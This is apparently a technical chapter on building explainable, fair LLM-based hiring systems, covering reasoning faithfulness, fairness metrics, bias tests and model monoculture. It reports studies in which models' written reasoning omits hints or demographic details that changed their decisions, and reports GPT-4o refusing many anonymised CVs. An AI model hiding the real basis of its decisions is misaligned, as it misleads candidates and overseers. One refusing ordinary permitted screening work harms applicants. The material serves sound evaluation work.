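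For Version B, the firm should test the whole system rather than combine suppliers' accounts of their parts. It can change one detail in a CV, rerun everything from the parser to the ranking, and see whether the rank moves. Testing ten details twenty times each takes 200 rankings per candidate. That is practical for the few candidates who ask for an explanation, but testing all 2,000 applicants would take 400,000 rankings a month.

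### Showing the model's reasoning

Displaying the model's own explanation takes much less work. In a design pattern called "think aloud", the system shows the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer. A recruiter might read that a candidate has six years' experience, lacks a certificate and therefore belongs in the middle of the list. If the CV lists nine years, the recruiter can spot the mistake.

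The text explains the ranking only if it contains the factors that determined the ranking. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. The reasoning has to be sufficient to determine the answer, and the model has to use it. If the model reaches its answer directly from the prompt, the reasoning can be a convincing justification added afterwards.

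To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question, for example that a professor favours answer B. They then check whether the model switches to B and whether it mentions the professor. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword count in which 87.5% of the models' thinking texts acknowledged such hints, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A system that shows users only the final answer would therefore hide most of these influences, even though the model had written them down.

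A model may also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested ordinary details in job applications. They gave seven models from 2025 1,336 CVs with job descriptions and asked whether to interview each candidate. For each attribute, they made two versions of a CV that differed in that attribute. They counted the attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped between versions.

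Gender and names associated with an ethnic group met this test in several models and changed the share of candidates invited by about 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers, usually without giving that as a reason.

In a loan application from the same study, the researchers changed only one sentence, which described the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, with the applicant's debts relative to income as the stated reason, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation sounds sensible on its own, so a reviewer who reads one file at a time has no reason to object.

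These effects are small, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of those detected across the hiring, loan and university admissions tests. In many other cases, the models did mention the attribute that affected them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, which is a reasonable objection to judging faithfulness by what a model mentions. A hint might lead the model to look at the facts differently, and the facts it then writes down might produce the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect on it. The paper's experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, but the point applies more widely. Still, the objection does not help the loan applicant much, because even if the model did reason from debts to a rejection, its explanation left out the sentence that changed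 the result.

Asking a model for reasons can also have side effects. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on CVs without names and found that prompting for an explanation may increase bias. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that two equally qualified people can get the same rejection with very different explanations. In its example, one candidate learns of a gap to close before applying again, while the other learns only that they do not meet the requirements. A test that compares only decisions would miss this difference.

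The problem is also unlikely to disappear with better models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports from pre-release tests that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what AI systems are doing.

The firm can still show the reasoning to its recruiters, who can check it against the CV. It should not copy that text into a rejection letter as the reason for the decision.

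### Linking claims to sources

A more modest design has the model link each factual claim to a supporting passage in the candidate's file. If a summary lists a chemistry degree, the recruiter can click on it and see the line in the CV. The firm's table of requirements already lists such links as required evidence.

To test the links, the firm can have someone check a sample by hand and calculate two figures. Suppose the assistant makes ten claims about a candidate and links nine of them to source passages, eight of which support the claim. Citation precision, the share of links that support their claim, is 8/9, or 89%. Citation recall, the share of claims with a supporting link, is 8/10, or 80%. The firm needs both figures because a system could reach perfect precision by linking only its easiest claims. It also needs to measure them on its own documents, because a scanned certificate is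 harder to cite correctly than a typed CV.

Even perfect links would not explain the ranking. They can show that a candidate has a chemistry degree, but not that the degree affected the rank. The model could also cite three true weaknesses and leave out the strength that should have outweighed them.

### Scoring each criterion separately

The firm can narrow what the model has to judge by fixing the criteria in advance. It asks the model to score the candidate separately on each requirement in the vacancy notice, with evidence for each score, rather than give an overall rank. A candidate who receives 2 out of 5 for payroll experience can then dispute that specific score.

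The way a model is asked for a judgement affects the quality of its answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. The models were asked for judgements in six ways, including pass or fail, a numerical score, a rating of each qualification and a comparison of two candidates. The researchers created the CVs with known differences in qualifications, and 15 specialists checked the job descriptions and the intended order of the CVs. Numerical scores generally reflected those differences better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When the models compared two candidates, their choice depended partly on which CV came first.

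Roy and colleagues also found that the models' decisions often did not match their justifications. Separate scores make some of these contradictions easy to catch. If the model rates every requirement as met but still recommends rejection, an ordinary program can flag the case for a recruiter.

But if the model also produces the overall rank, nobody knows how it weighed the criteria. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tried to estimate these implicit weights with an experimental method that labour economists use to study human recruiters. The model gave very little direct weight to gender and ethnicity, but its scoring still varied with a candidate's perceived gender, ethnicity and educational background. A firm would have to repeat such an experiment for each model version to find out what its own selection policy was.

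### Extracting facts and applying a formula

To avoid this, the firm can take the decision away from the foundation model altogether. The model reads each CV and fills in a form with a few facts. A small interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow in full, then calculates the score. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

Each x is a fact converted to a number between 0 and 1, and each w is a weight that the firm has chosen and published. Suppose the firm uses four criteria to hire a bookkeeper. Experience counts up to five years, so three years become 3/5 = 0.6. The other three criteria are either met or not met.

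| Criterion | Weight | What the model found in the CV | Value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of bookkeeping, up to five | 0.40 | Three years | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Accounting certificate | 0.30 | Yes, page 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Payroll software | 0.20 | Not found | 0 | 0.00 |
| Working knowledge of German | 0.10 | Yes, page 2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.64 |

If the firm interviews everyone who scores at least 0.70, this candidate misses by 0.06. The candidate would have reached 0.84 with payroll software on the CV. Nine more months of bookkeeping would also have been enough, because 0.75/5 × 0.40 = 0.06. This explanation is exact because it uses the same calculation that produced the decision, whereas LIME can only approximate one like it.

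This also makes clear who is responsible for what. If the candidate did list payroll software on the CV, the extraction failed and a recruiter can correct the form. If the candidate thinks 0.20 is too much weight for a program that people learn in a week, the complaint is about the firm's policy, and the head of recruitment has to answer it.

The weak point is the extraction. If the model gets 97% of individual facts right and its errors are independent, all four facts will be correct for 0.97⁴ = 89% of candidates, so around 230 of 2,000 applicants a month would have at least one wrong entry. Many of those errors would not change the result, but some would. Before calculating any scores, the firm can send candidates the completed form and let them correct it. Candidates can check whether an entry such as "payroll software: not found" is true, even though few of them could usefully check a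 language model's reasoning.

The model may also read vague wording more generously for some people than for others, such as by counting "helped with the accounts" as bookkeeping for one candidate but not another. The firm can test for this by giving the extractor identical work histories under different names. This is much easier than testing a free-form ranking because each fact has a right answer.

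Four numbers may leave out too much. Someone who has kept a charity's books unpaid for ten years may be the best candidate and still get no points for experience, depending on how the firm defined it. A foundation model given the whole CV could detect that experience. The fixed formula therefore suits an early stage with clear requirements, where the firm has to treat thousands of people consistently. For a senior post with eight applicants, recruiters can read the CVs themselves. For hiring between these extremes, the model can flag unusual cases for a recruiter without changing the score.

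The design also keeps the weights as the firm set them when the provider updates its model. An update can affect only the extraction, which the firm can recheck on a few hundred CVs whose facts it already knows.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI is technically easy compared with providing explanations, but the firm still has to decide which component does it. The model should not be responsible for the notice, because a system prompt that gives the assistant a human name and a friendly manner may lead it to present itself as a member of staff. An instruction to disclose that it is software may also fail in an unusual conversation. Ordinary program code can instead add a fixed notice to every message and show it at the top of any chat.

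A notice should tell people which part the AI played. Version B ranks candidates, drafts letters for a recruiter to approve, and books interviews without human involvement, so the phrase "AI-assisted recruitment" would not tell a candidate what the AI did in their case. A more useful notice for a rejection might be: "Software ranked your application. A recruiter read the ranking and approved this letter." It should also tell the candidate how to ask for a review.

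If candidates learn about the ranking only from the rejection letter, it is too late for them to write a CV that software can read or to correct the extracted facts. The application form is a better place for the first notice.

The second sentence of that notice has to be true. If the approval times show a recruiter approved forty letters in two minutes, nobody read the rankings, and the firm should change the process before sending the notice again.

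### What providers disclose about their models

The firm's own documentation depends on what the model's provider publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each adequate disclosure. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Google scored 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

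Many of the things a deployer would want to know are among those that companies rarely publish.

| What the firm might want to know | What the 13 companies published |
|---|---|
| How much of the training data concerns jobs and careers, and in which languages? | Eight disclosed nothing about the data's size, languages or subject mix |
| Did the model see the published test questions during training? | No company adequately disclosed the overlap |
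| Which risks did the provider test before release, and what did it find? | Four published risk results when they released the model |
| How well do the provider's safety measures work? | Three published an evaluation |
| How does the provider name and retire versions? | At least six published no protocol |
| What changed in the latest version? | All published a change log |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee better documentation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release weights, but they ranked in the bottom half of the index.

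The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. The researchers made several indicators stricter, introduced 55 new ones, left only nine unchanged and scored some companies for the first time. Some disclosures did stop, however. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but a year later it no longer did. Companies were also less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of those it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

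The scores are for the companies' main models as of May 2025, so a firm choosing a model today should check the current documents. The index also covers only public information, and a large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

IBM's score is strong evidence that a commercial company can disclose this kind of information. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation in scores to companies' own choices, although they also see industry-wide reasons for secrecy, such as copyright lawsuits over training data. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because their customers take on the model's risks and ask more questions. The firm can consider these scores when it chooses a provider. For extracting four facts from a CV, a well-documented model may be good enough even if a more secretive company's model writes better letters.

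### Instructions that nobody can see in full

A provider's documents also leave out many of the instructions that the model follows in a particular product. In a system like Version B, the provider may add a hidden system prompt, and a software company that resells the model may add another. The firm writes its own, and a recruiter's saved preferences can add more. The model receives all of these instructions together, and usually the provider's take priority over the deployer's, and the deployer's over the user's.

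Each company can read only its own layer, so the firm could not find the software company's word limit on rejection letters. Users normally see only what they typed themselves. *Position is Power* points out that this leaves no party well placed to see all the layers.

A firm cannot reliably learn a model's instructions by asking the model. A system prompt that Microsoft suggests to customers of its Azure OpenAI service tells the model to decline to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". If the model does describe its instructions, the firm has nothing to check the description against.

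Public disclosure is of limited help here. A company can earn the Transparency Index's point for system prompts by publishing the default prompt of one distribution channel, such as its own chatbot. A firm building on the company's model may be using a different channel with a different prompt.

Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep prompts secret, since a prompt can contain commercial know-how and attackers can use it to look for weaknesses. An auditor could still review the prompts by collecting each company's layer under a confidentiality agreement and reading the layers together. *Position is Power* recommends including system prompts in audits, partly because it found that models treat demographic details differently when those details are in the system prompt instead of the user's message.

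If a supplier refuses to show its prompt to anyone, the firm can still ask that every response include a fingerprint of the prompt, made with the same kind of hash function that protects the traces. The firm would not learn the instructions, but it would know when they changed and could rerun its tests.

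## Building in fairness when one model serves many tasks

The firm has to decide what its fairness tests should measure before it can rerun them after a change of prompt. Besides the four-fifths rule, researchers use several measures that are more exact, and the two most common can be written as short formulas.

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system selects an applicant, Y = 1 that the applicant is in fact suitable, and A the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "given that". Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

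P(Ŷ = 1 | A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = women)

Equalised odds also takes account of who is suitable:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = men) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = women), for y = 0 and y = 1

Under this measure, suitable men and suitable women have the same chance of selection, and so do unsuitable men and unsuitable women.

In the earlier example, Version A failed both measures. Its selection rates were unequal, and it rejected suitable women more often than suitable men. It also selected 3.3% of the unsuitable men (25 of 750) but 2.0% of the unsuitable women (15 of 750).

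A system can also satisfy one measure and violate the other. Suppose 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women are suitable for a vacancy, and a perfect model selects exactly those people. The model satisfies equalised odds but not parity, because it selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. To reach parity, the firm would have to turn down suitable men or select unsuitable women. The HR director, who owns the fair-ranking requirement, makes that choice.

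### The argument that a general-purpose model cannot be fair

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model cannot meet even one fairness measure across all its uses. It reviews the definitions developed for classical systems and finds that each either makes no sense for a general model or is infeasible in practice.

The simplest definition is fairness through unawareness: the model never sees the protected attribute. A lender can delete the gender column from a table, but ordinary text has no such column. One example is a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal, so she had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting "Portugal" breaks the sentence, and replacing it with "a country" removes the reason the trip was easy.

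Demographic parity and equalised odds need a population in which someone can count who is selected, such as the firm's applicants in Version A. But a language model learns from text rather than a table of people, and then serves lenders, hospitals and schools in many countries. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no non-trivial model can be fair on every possible distribution of data.

The attributes a model should ignore depend on the task. A lender should disregard gender, but a doctor may need to know that a patient is pregnant, and someone editing an email about a dispute at work may need the model to track who is a man and who is a woman. Removing this information from the model for one task makes it worse at another.

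Fair components don't guarantee a fair system either. Suppose Version B checks the formal requirements in one step and rates experience in another, and each check alone would satisfy parity by passing 60 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. If the two checks pass mostly the same men but often different women, the whole system might let through 50 men and 30 women. The ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's would then be 0.60.

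The title is stronger than the argument supports. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their case mathematically, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy these measures. The proof they cite rules out fairness across all distributions at once, but an employer needs it on only one. They also recommend evaluations for specific contexts, which answers their own argument, because the firm can measure how Version B ranks its own applicants regardless of what the same model does in a hospital. Their argument still gives strong reason to distrust general certificates, since the firm learns very little about its own ranking from a provider's claim that the model is fair.

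### How narrow a use has to be

Hiring is too broad a use to test as a whole, because bias can favor women in one hiring decision and men in another. For *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models 120 real CVs under different names or pronouns. In separate requests, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all models, women were about 14% more likely to get the job than men with identical CVs, yet most models offered women less money. The overall pay gap was under three cents on the dollar, but one model's gap for consulting jobs reached 11 cents.

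The work comes from a 2024 thesis and covers models such as LLaMA 2 and GPT-4, so newer models may behave differently. It still shows why the firm needs to test the two tasks separately, since a fair ranking doesn't guarantee that the salaries in Version B's draft offers are fair.

Even when a model does only one task, such as screening job applicants, it may need a separate fairness test for each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor pymetrics had screened them all with classical models, not language models, that scored how applicants played online games. Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths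 rule.

The result changed when the researchers examined each position separately, as US guidelines do. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio fell below 0.80 and the difference was significant on a standard statistical test. By that standard, 10.6% of positions disadvantaged Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The vendor had tried to remove bias from each model before release, so the result is also discouraging for that classical approach. The true extent of adverse impact may be greater, because only 40% of applicants stated their race.

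A single company-wide ratio could hide the same kind of problem in Version B. The firm should calculate the ratio for each vacancy, or for groups of similar vacancies when too few people apply to each one.

### A name-swap test on 1,000 CVs

Selection rates can't tell the firm whether the model reacted to gender or to real differences between the applicants. A name-swap test can. Staff run 1,000 CVs through Version B twice, once under the name Anna Weber and once under Paul Weber, and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the system selects 300 CVs under Anna's name and 260 under Paul's:

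| | Selected as Paul | Rejected as Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as Anna | 230 | 70 |
| Rejected as Anna | 30 | 670 |

The ratio of selection rates is 260/300 = 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the 900 CVs with the same result under both names contain no information about which name the system prefers. That information is in the other 100, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the name had no effect, those 100 should split roughly evenly, but they split 70 to 30. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, gives

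χ² = (70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 16,000 tests. An ordinary comparison of 30% with 26%, which ignores the pairing, would barely reach significance (z = 1.99, with the usual threshold at 1.96).

Both results are correct. The gap is too small for the rule of thumb to flag, and the name clearly influences the system. If the firm has promised that gender plays no part in the ranking, it has broken that promise.

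Some of the 100 changes may be random variation in the model's answers, so staff should also run the CVs twice under the same name and see how many results change. They should use many names, because a single name can suggest age or social class as well as gender. The test also can't detect differences that don't depend on the name, such as a penalty for career breaks.

### Fairness trained into the base model

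If a name does affect the ranking, someone has to intervene, and the earliest opportunity is when the provider trains the model. In their second case study, Hopkins and colleagues examined what happens to fairness when one company builds it into a base model and another fine-tunes that model.

They treat both fairness measures as forms of independence. Under demographic parity, knowing someone's group reveals nothing about the model's prediction. Under equalised odds, it reveals nothing more once you know whether the person is suitable. A developer can encourage this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

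loss = prediction error + α × unfairness

A larger α gives fairness more weight. For a simplified model, the researchers derived a bound on what fine-tuning can then do:

(ε′ / ε) · c₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η · c₂

Here ε measures how strongly the base model's output depends on a protected attribute such as gender, and ε′ is the same quantity after fine-tuning. The size of the newly learned weights is ‖r‖, and η measures how far the second company misses its own fairness goal, such as one for age. The terms c₁ and c₂ depend on the models. The formula allows ε′ to be large, so fine-tuning can undo the original fairness. But this raises the left side and so requires larger weights, which can make it harder to keep η small.

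In the experiment, small image classifiers had to distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs. The background, land or water, stood in for a protected group because water birds mostly appear on water. The researchers trained more than 10,000 models with different penalties at the base and downstream stages. The stronger the penalty in the base model, the more accuracy the downstream developer had to give up for a given level of fairness. The base model's penalty also affected the available trade-offs more than the downstream developer's own penalty did.

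That last finding may partly reflect the design, because the researchers fine-tuned only the final layer, which left the second developer little to change. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to language models. Hopkins and colleagues also stress that their result is not an argument against fairness in base models, because a provider that ignores fairness also restricts its customers, in other ways. A firm that fine-tunes a model can't treat a fairness result from before fine-tuning as evidence that the tuned model is fair.

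### Instructions in the prompt

A firm that uses a hosted model can intervene most easily by telling it in the prompt to ignore gender and race. Early studies found that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, repeated such tests with models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They changed the names on real IT CVs and tried four instructions, ranging from a brief legal reminder to detailed fairness principles. With a bare prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

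They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. With the same anti-bias instructions in place, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. The gaps always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

The gaps were also hard to predict. When given text from Meta's careers page and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for written reasoning first removed the gaps, but adding the top-10% rule brought them back. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the bias, but the bias stayed about the same size when they deleted that language.

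This supports Anthis and colleagues' concern about context more directly than their own examples do, because here the task stayed the same and only the surrounding text changed. The firm therefore has to test Version B's complete prompt, with its real vacancy notices. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so even their realistic prompts were simpler than Version B's.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested, in Japanese, an instruction to completely disregard a candidate's name and gender. They converted 60 CVs to the standard Japanese format, assigned them 12 pairs of male and female names, and had five models, ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), score them from 1 to 10. Without the instruction, women's names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. The instruction reduced this effect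 by only 0.023 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Llama 3.3 was the only model that showed no significant effect without the instruction, but with it the effect grew slightly and became significant.

The researchers tried only one wording, and another might work better. But Gerszberg and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from asking for fairness or for reasons. Asking for reasons made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer candidates, so a firm that adds such an instruction should check the overall selection rate as well as the gap.

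Where a demographic detail appears in the prompt also matters. *Position is Power* tested six commercial models from 2024 with 50 demographic labels, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader". Each label referred to the user and appeared either in the system prompt ("You are talking to…") or in the user's message ("I am…"). The models then described all 50 groups, and a separate program rated how negative each description was.

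Bias here means how much the negativity of a group's description varied with the audience. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was higher for five of the six models when the detail was in the system prompt, by as much as 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference.

The models also ranked cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as four patients waiting for an organ. For most models, identifying the user in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given to an unidentified user than identifying the user elsewhere did. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients depending on where the user was identified as Black.

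These details describe the user, so the study does not measure bias against job candidates. It is relevant to Version B because the software company might personalise replies by adding a recruiter's age or religion from their profile to the system prompt, which could change how applicants rank. The company gains nothing from including those details and can leave them out.

### Editing the model's internals

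Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed how the model processes a CV. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers ran models on short invented scenarios about people of different races and genders, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gave them a direction, u, along which the model represents the attribute. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups along that direction:

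v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If texts about women average 3 on this scale and texts about men average 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit sets every CV's position to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Across four open-weight models, the edit typically reduced the gaps to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also worked on CVs that omitted names but listed membership of an alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

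The result weakens one step in the impossibility argument. Anthis and colleagues considered it infeasible to remove an attribute for one task without damaging others. An edit applied while the model runs doesn't change the model's weights, so it can be turned on for ranking and off for letters.

The firm can make this edit only if it runs the model itself, which is another reason to use open weights for ranking. The firm also has to know in advance which attributes to neutralise. The study compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and did not cover age or disability.

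### Removing the name

A firm that uses a hosted model still controls the data it sends. Hoffstedde and colleagues used a filter to replace every name with a placeholder before the CV reached the model. In their statistical analysis, a woman's name raised the score by 0.139 points, and removing the name eliminated 0.135 points of that increase.

The two versions of each CV differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical, and no gender effect could remain. This near-total success therefore shows only that the filter found the names and that the name had carried the signal. The CVs of real men and women also differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that real applicants would receive equal treatment.

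The identical CVs provided a useful measure of noise. The models gave different scores to 17% of the identical pairs, even though the researchers had set them to answer as consistently as possible. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. If Version B treated a refusal as a low score, a step meant to make hiring fairer would cause people to be rejected at random.

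Removing names is easy and works with any model, so the firm should do it. But proxies remain, such as the colleges and clubs that skewed the results of Amazon's experimental tool, and an applicant's graduation year reveals their approximate age.

The firm can extend the name-swap test to these proxies, for example by changing "women's chess club" to "chess club" and running the CV again. It can then remove the details that affect the result but have no bearing on the job. Some details are both proxies and relevant evidence. A secondary school in Hamburg suggests where an applicant comes from, but may also be the only evidence that they speak German. The four-fact form for the bookkeeping job helps because the formula receives only "working knowledge of German: yes", not the school's name. The school can then influence the score only if it affects how the model fills in the form.

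### When many employers use similar models

A firm could pass all these tests and still contribute to a problem that no single employer can see. A good candidate wrongly rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, or models that make the same errors, the next application may fail for the same reason. Researchers call this a monoculture, after fields of identical crops that a single disease can wipe out.

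The best evidence from real hiring is the pymetrics data, again from classical models. Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 models served more than one employer, so someone who applied to two employers sharing a model could receive the same score from both. Outcomes were related even when the models differed, partly because pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

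In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes by comparing 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% for random choices.

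Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but if this pattern has continued, employers who each buy the best model available will make more similar decisions.

The researchers then simulated a job market in which 20 employers each invite the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers ranked people independently at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would receive no invitation. When 20 language models did the ranking, around 20% received none.

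*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examines who those people are. The researchers tested ten open-weight models, all from 2025 or later and each from a different provider. Every model had to choose between two invented candidates for one of 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name to signal race and gender, and the graduation year to signal an age under 35 or over 45. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other person more than half the time.

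The study tested each model as a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and as a post-trained model, which was further trained to follow instructions. The share of candidates excluded rose from 5.6% with the base models to 17.3% with the post-trained ones. After post-training, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, gender and age. Age explained most of the difference, with average rates of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones.

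Most fairness tests of hiring models focus on race and gender. These results suggest that the firm should test for age bias at least as carefully. Age is also the basis of the group claim in *Mobley v. Workday*.

### What counts as too much agreement

Employers sometimes agree for good reason. If someone without a driving licence applies for ten driving jobs, ten careful recruiters working independently will all reject them. Any measure of monoculture therefore depends on how much agreement the researchers would expect without monoculture, and no such baseline accounts for everything.

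| Finding | Baseline | What the baseline leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| In a simulation by Bommasani and colleagues, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1% | 10 applications, if decisions were independent | Some applicants are weaker for most jobs |
| In the multiple-choice test by Kim and colleagues, two wrong models agreed 60% of the time | 33%, if they picked wrong answers at random | Some wrong answers are more tempting than others |
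| In the job market simulated by Kim and colleagues, around 20% of applicants received no invitation | 0.3%, if employers ranked people at random | Some CVs are a poor fit for the job |
| In the study by Bone and colleagues, exclusion reached 21.7% for one group | 12.2%, for the group with the lowest rate | Names can also suggest social class |

Bommasani and colleagues defend their baseline with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The independent baseline very accurately predicted the share of applicants rejected everywhere. However, the economists had designed the CVs to be about equally attractive, so the companies had little reason to agree on which applicants were weak. The comparison can't show how often human recruiters would agree about real applicants, who differ much more.

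The study's simulation provides a better defence. When pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, 52 of them recommended even the least successful applicant. So at least by the vendor's standards, everyone in the sample was suitable for something.

Bone and colleagues go furthest in separating justified agreement from shared bias. They averaged each candidate's results over all eight demographic versions, so that the average reflected the candidate's skills and career. After post-training, the correlation between models on this measure rose by 0.38, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Most of the increase in exclusion may therefore come from models getting better at recognising the stronger candidate. Differences in skills or career cannot explain the gap between older and younger candidates, because the same skills and career appeared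 with both graduation years. That gap is the most solid finding on monoculture in language models, although it rests on short invented profiles rather than full CVs.

Similar decisions can help some applicants. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, each employer could hire one person and each applicant could accept one job. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because those the model ranked highest had several offers to choose from. Sending many applications also gave people less of an advantage. Applicants who sent thirty applications instead of one were about twice as likely to get a job, compared with seven times as likely when rankings were random. However, employers were less likely to hire the best candidates.

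### What a different model can fix

If most of the firm's competitors use one popular model, the firm could choose another. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, exclusion fell considerably when employers stopped sharing a single model. Among employers using different models, exclusion was only a little higher when all the models came from one company, or when every employer used a provider's latest model, than when employers picked at random.

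A different model can therefore help an applicant harmed by a quirk of one system, such as an odd output for an unusual job title. It won't help much with a bias that most models share. In the study by Bone and colleagues, eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training, so an employer who switched providers would probably still have had the problem.

The same limit applies if Version B uses two models to rank applicants and treats their agreement as reassurance. Suppose each model wrongly rejects 20 of 100 suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, both reject about four of the same people, so the second model accepts about 16 of the 20 that the first rejected. If their errors overlap heavily, both might reject 15 of the same people, and the second model accepts only five. The firm can check how much the errors overlap by having recruiters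 assess a sample of CVs and counting the suitable applicants whom both models rejected.

The bookkeeping formula is another way to reduce monoculture. If employers use the same model only to extract facts and each sets its own weights for those facts, an applicant who scores badly with one employer may do well with another. Employers would still share any extraction errors that applicants do not correct.

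No employer can measure the overall effect, because none of them sees the others' decisions. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to run standard audits that compare biases across firms. These audits would need outcomes from many employers for the same applicants or the same test CVs. Bommasani and colleagues could obtain such data only because a vendor agreed to share its records.

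## Keeping personal data separate and removable

Audits across employers would create more copies of each application, and an applicant may later want them all deleted. With Version A, the firm can do this completely by removing the applicant's row from the training table, retraining the model on the remaining rows and discarding the old model. The new model can't reveal the applicant's record because it was never trained on it. Retraining takes little compute, but the firm can no longer rerun past decisions on the discarded model.

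With Version B, the firm can neither retrain a hosted foundation model nor search its training data. A candidate's details can enter a model's weights in three ways: the provider copies them from a public web page, the provider trains on text that customers send, or the firm fine-tunes a model on its own applications. The firm can forbid training on customers' text by contract and can decide against fine-tuning, but it can't control what the provider copied from the web.

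### What models memorise

Training adjusts a model's weights to better predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some passages affect the weights so strongly that the model can later reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

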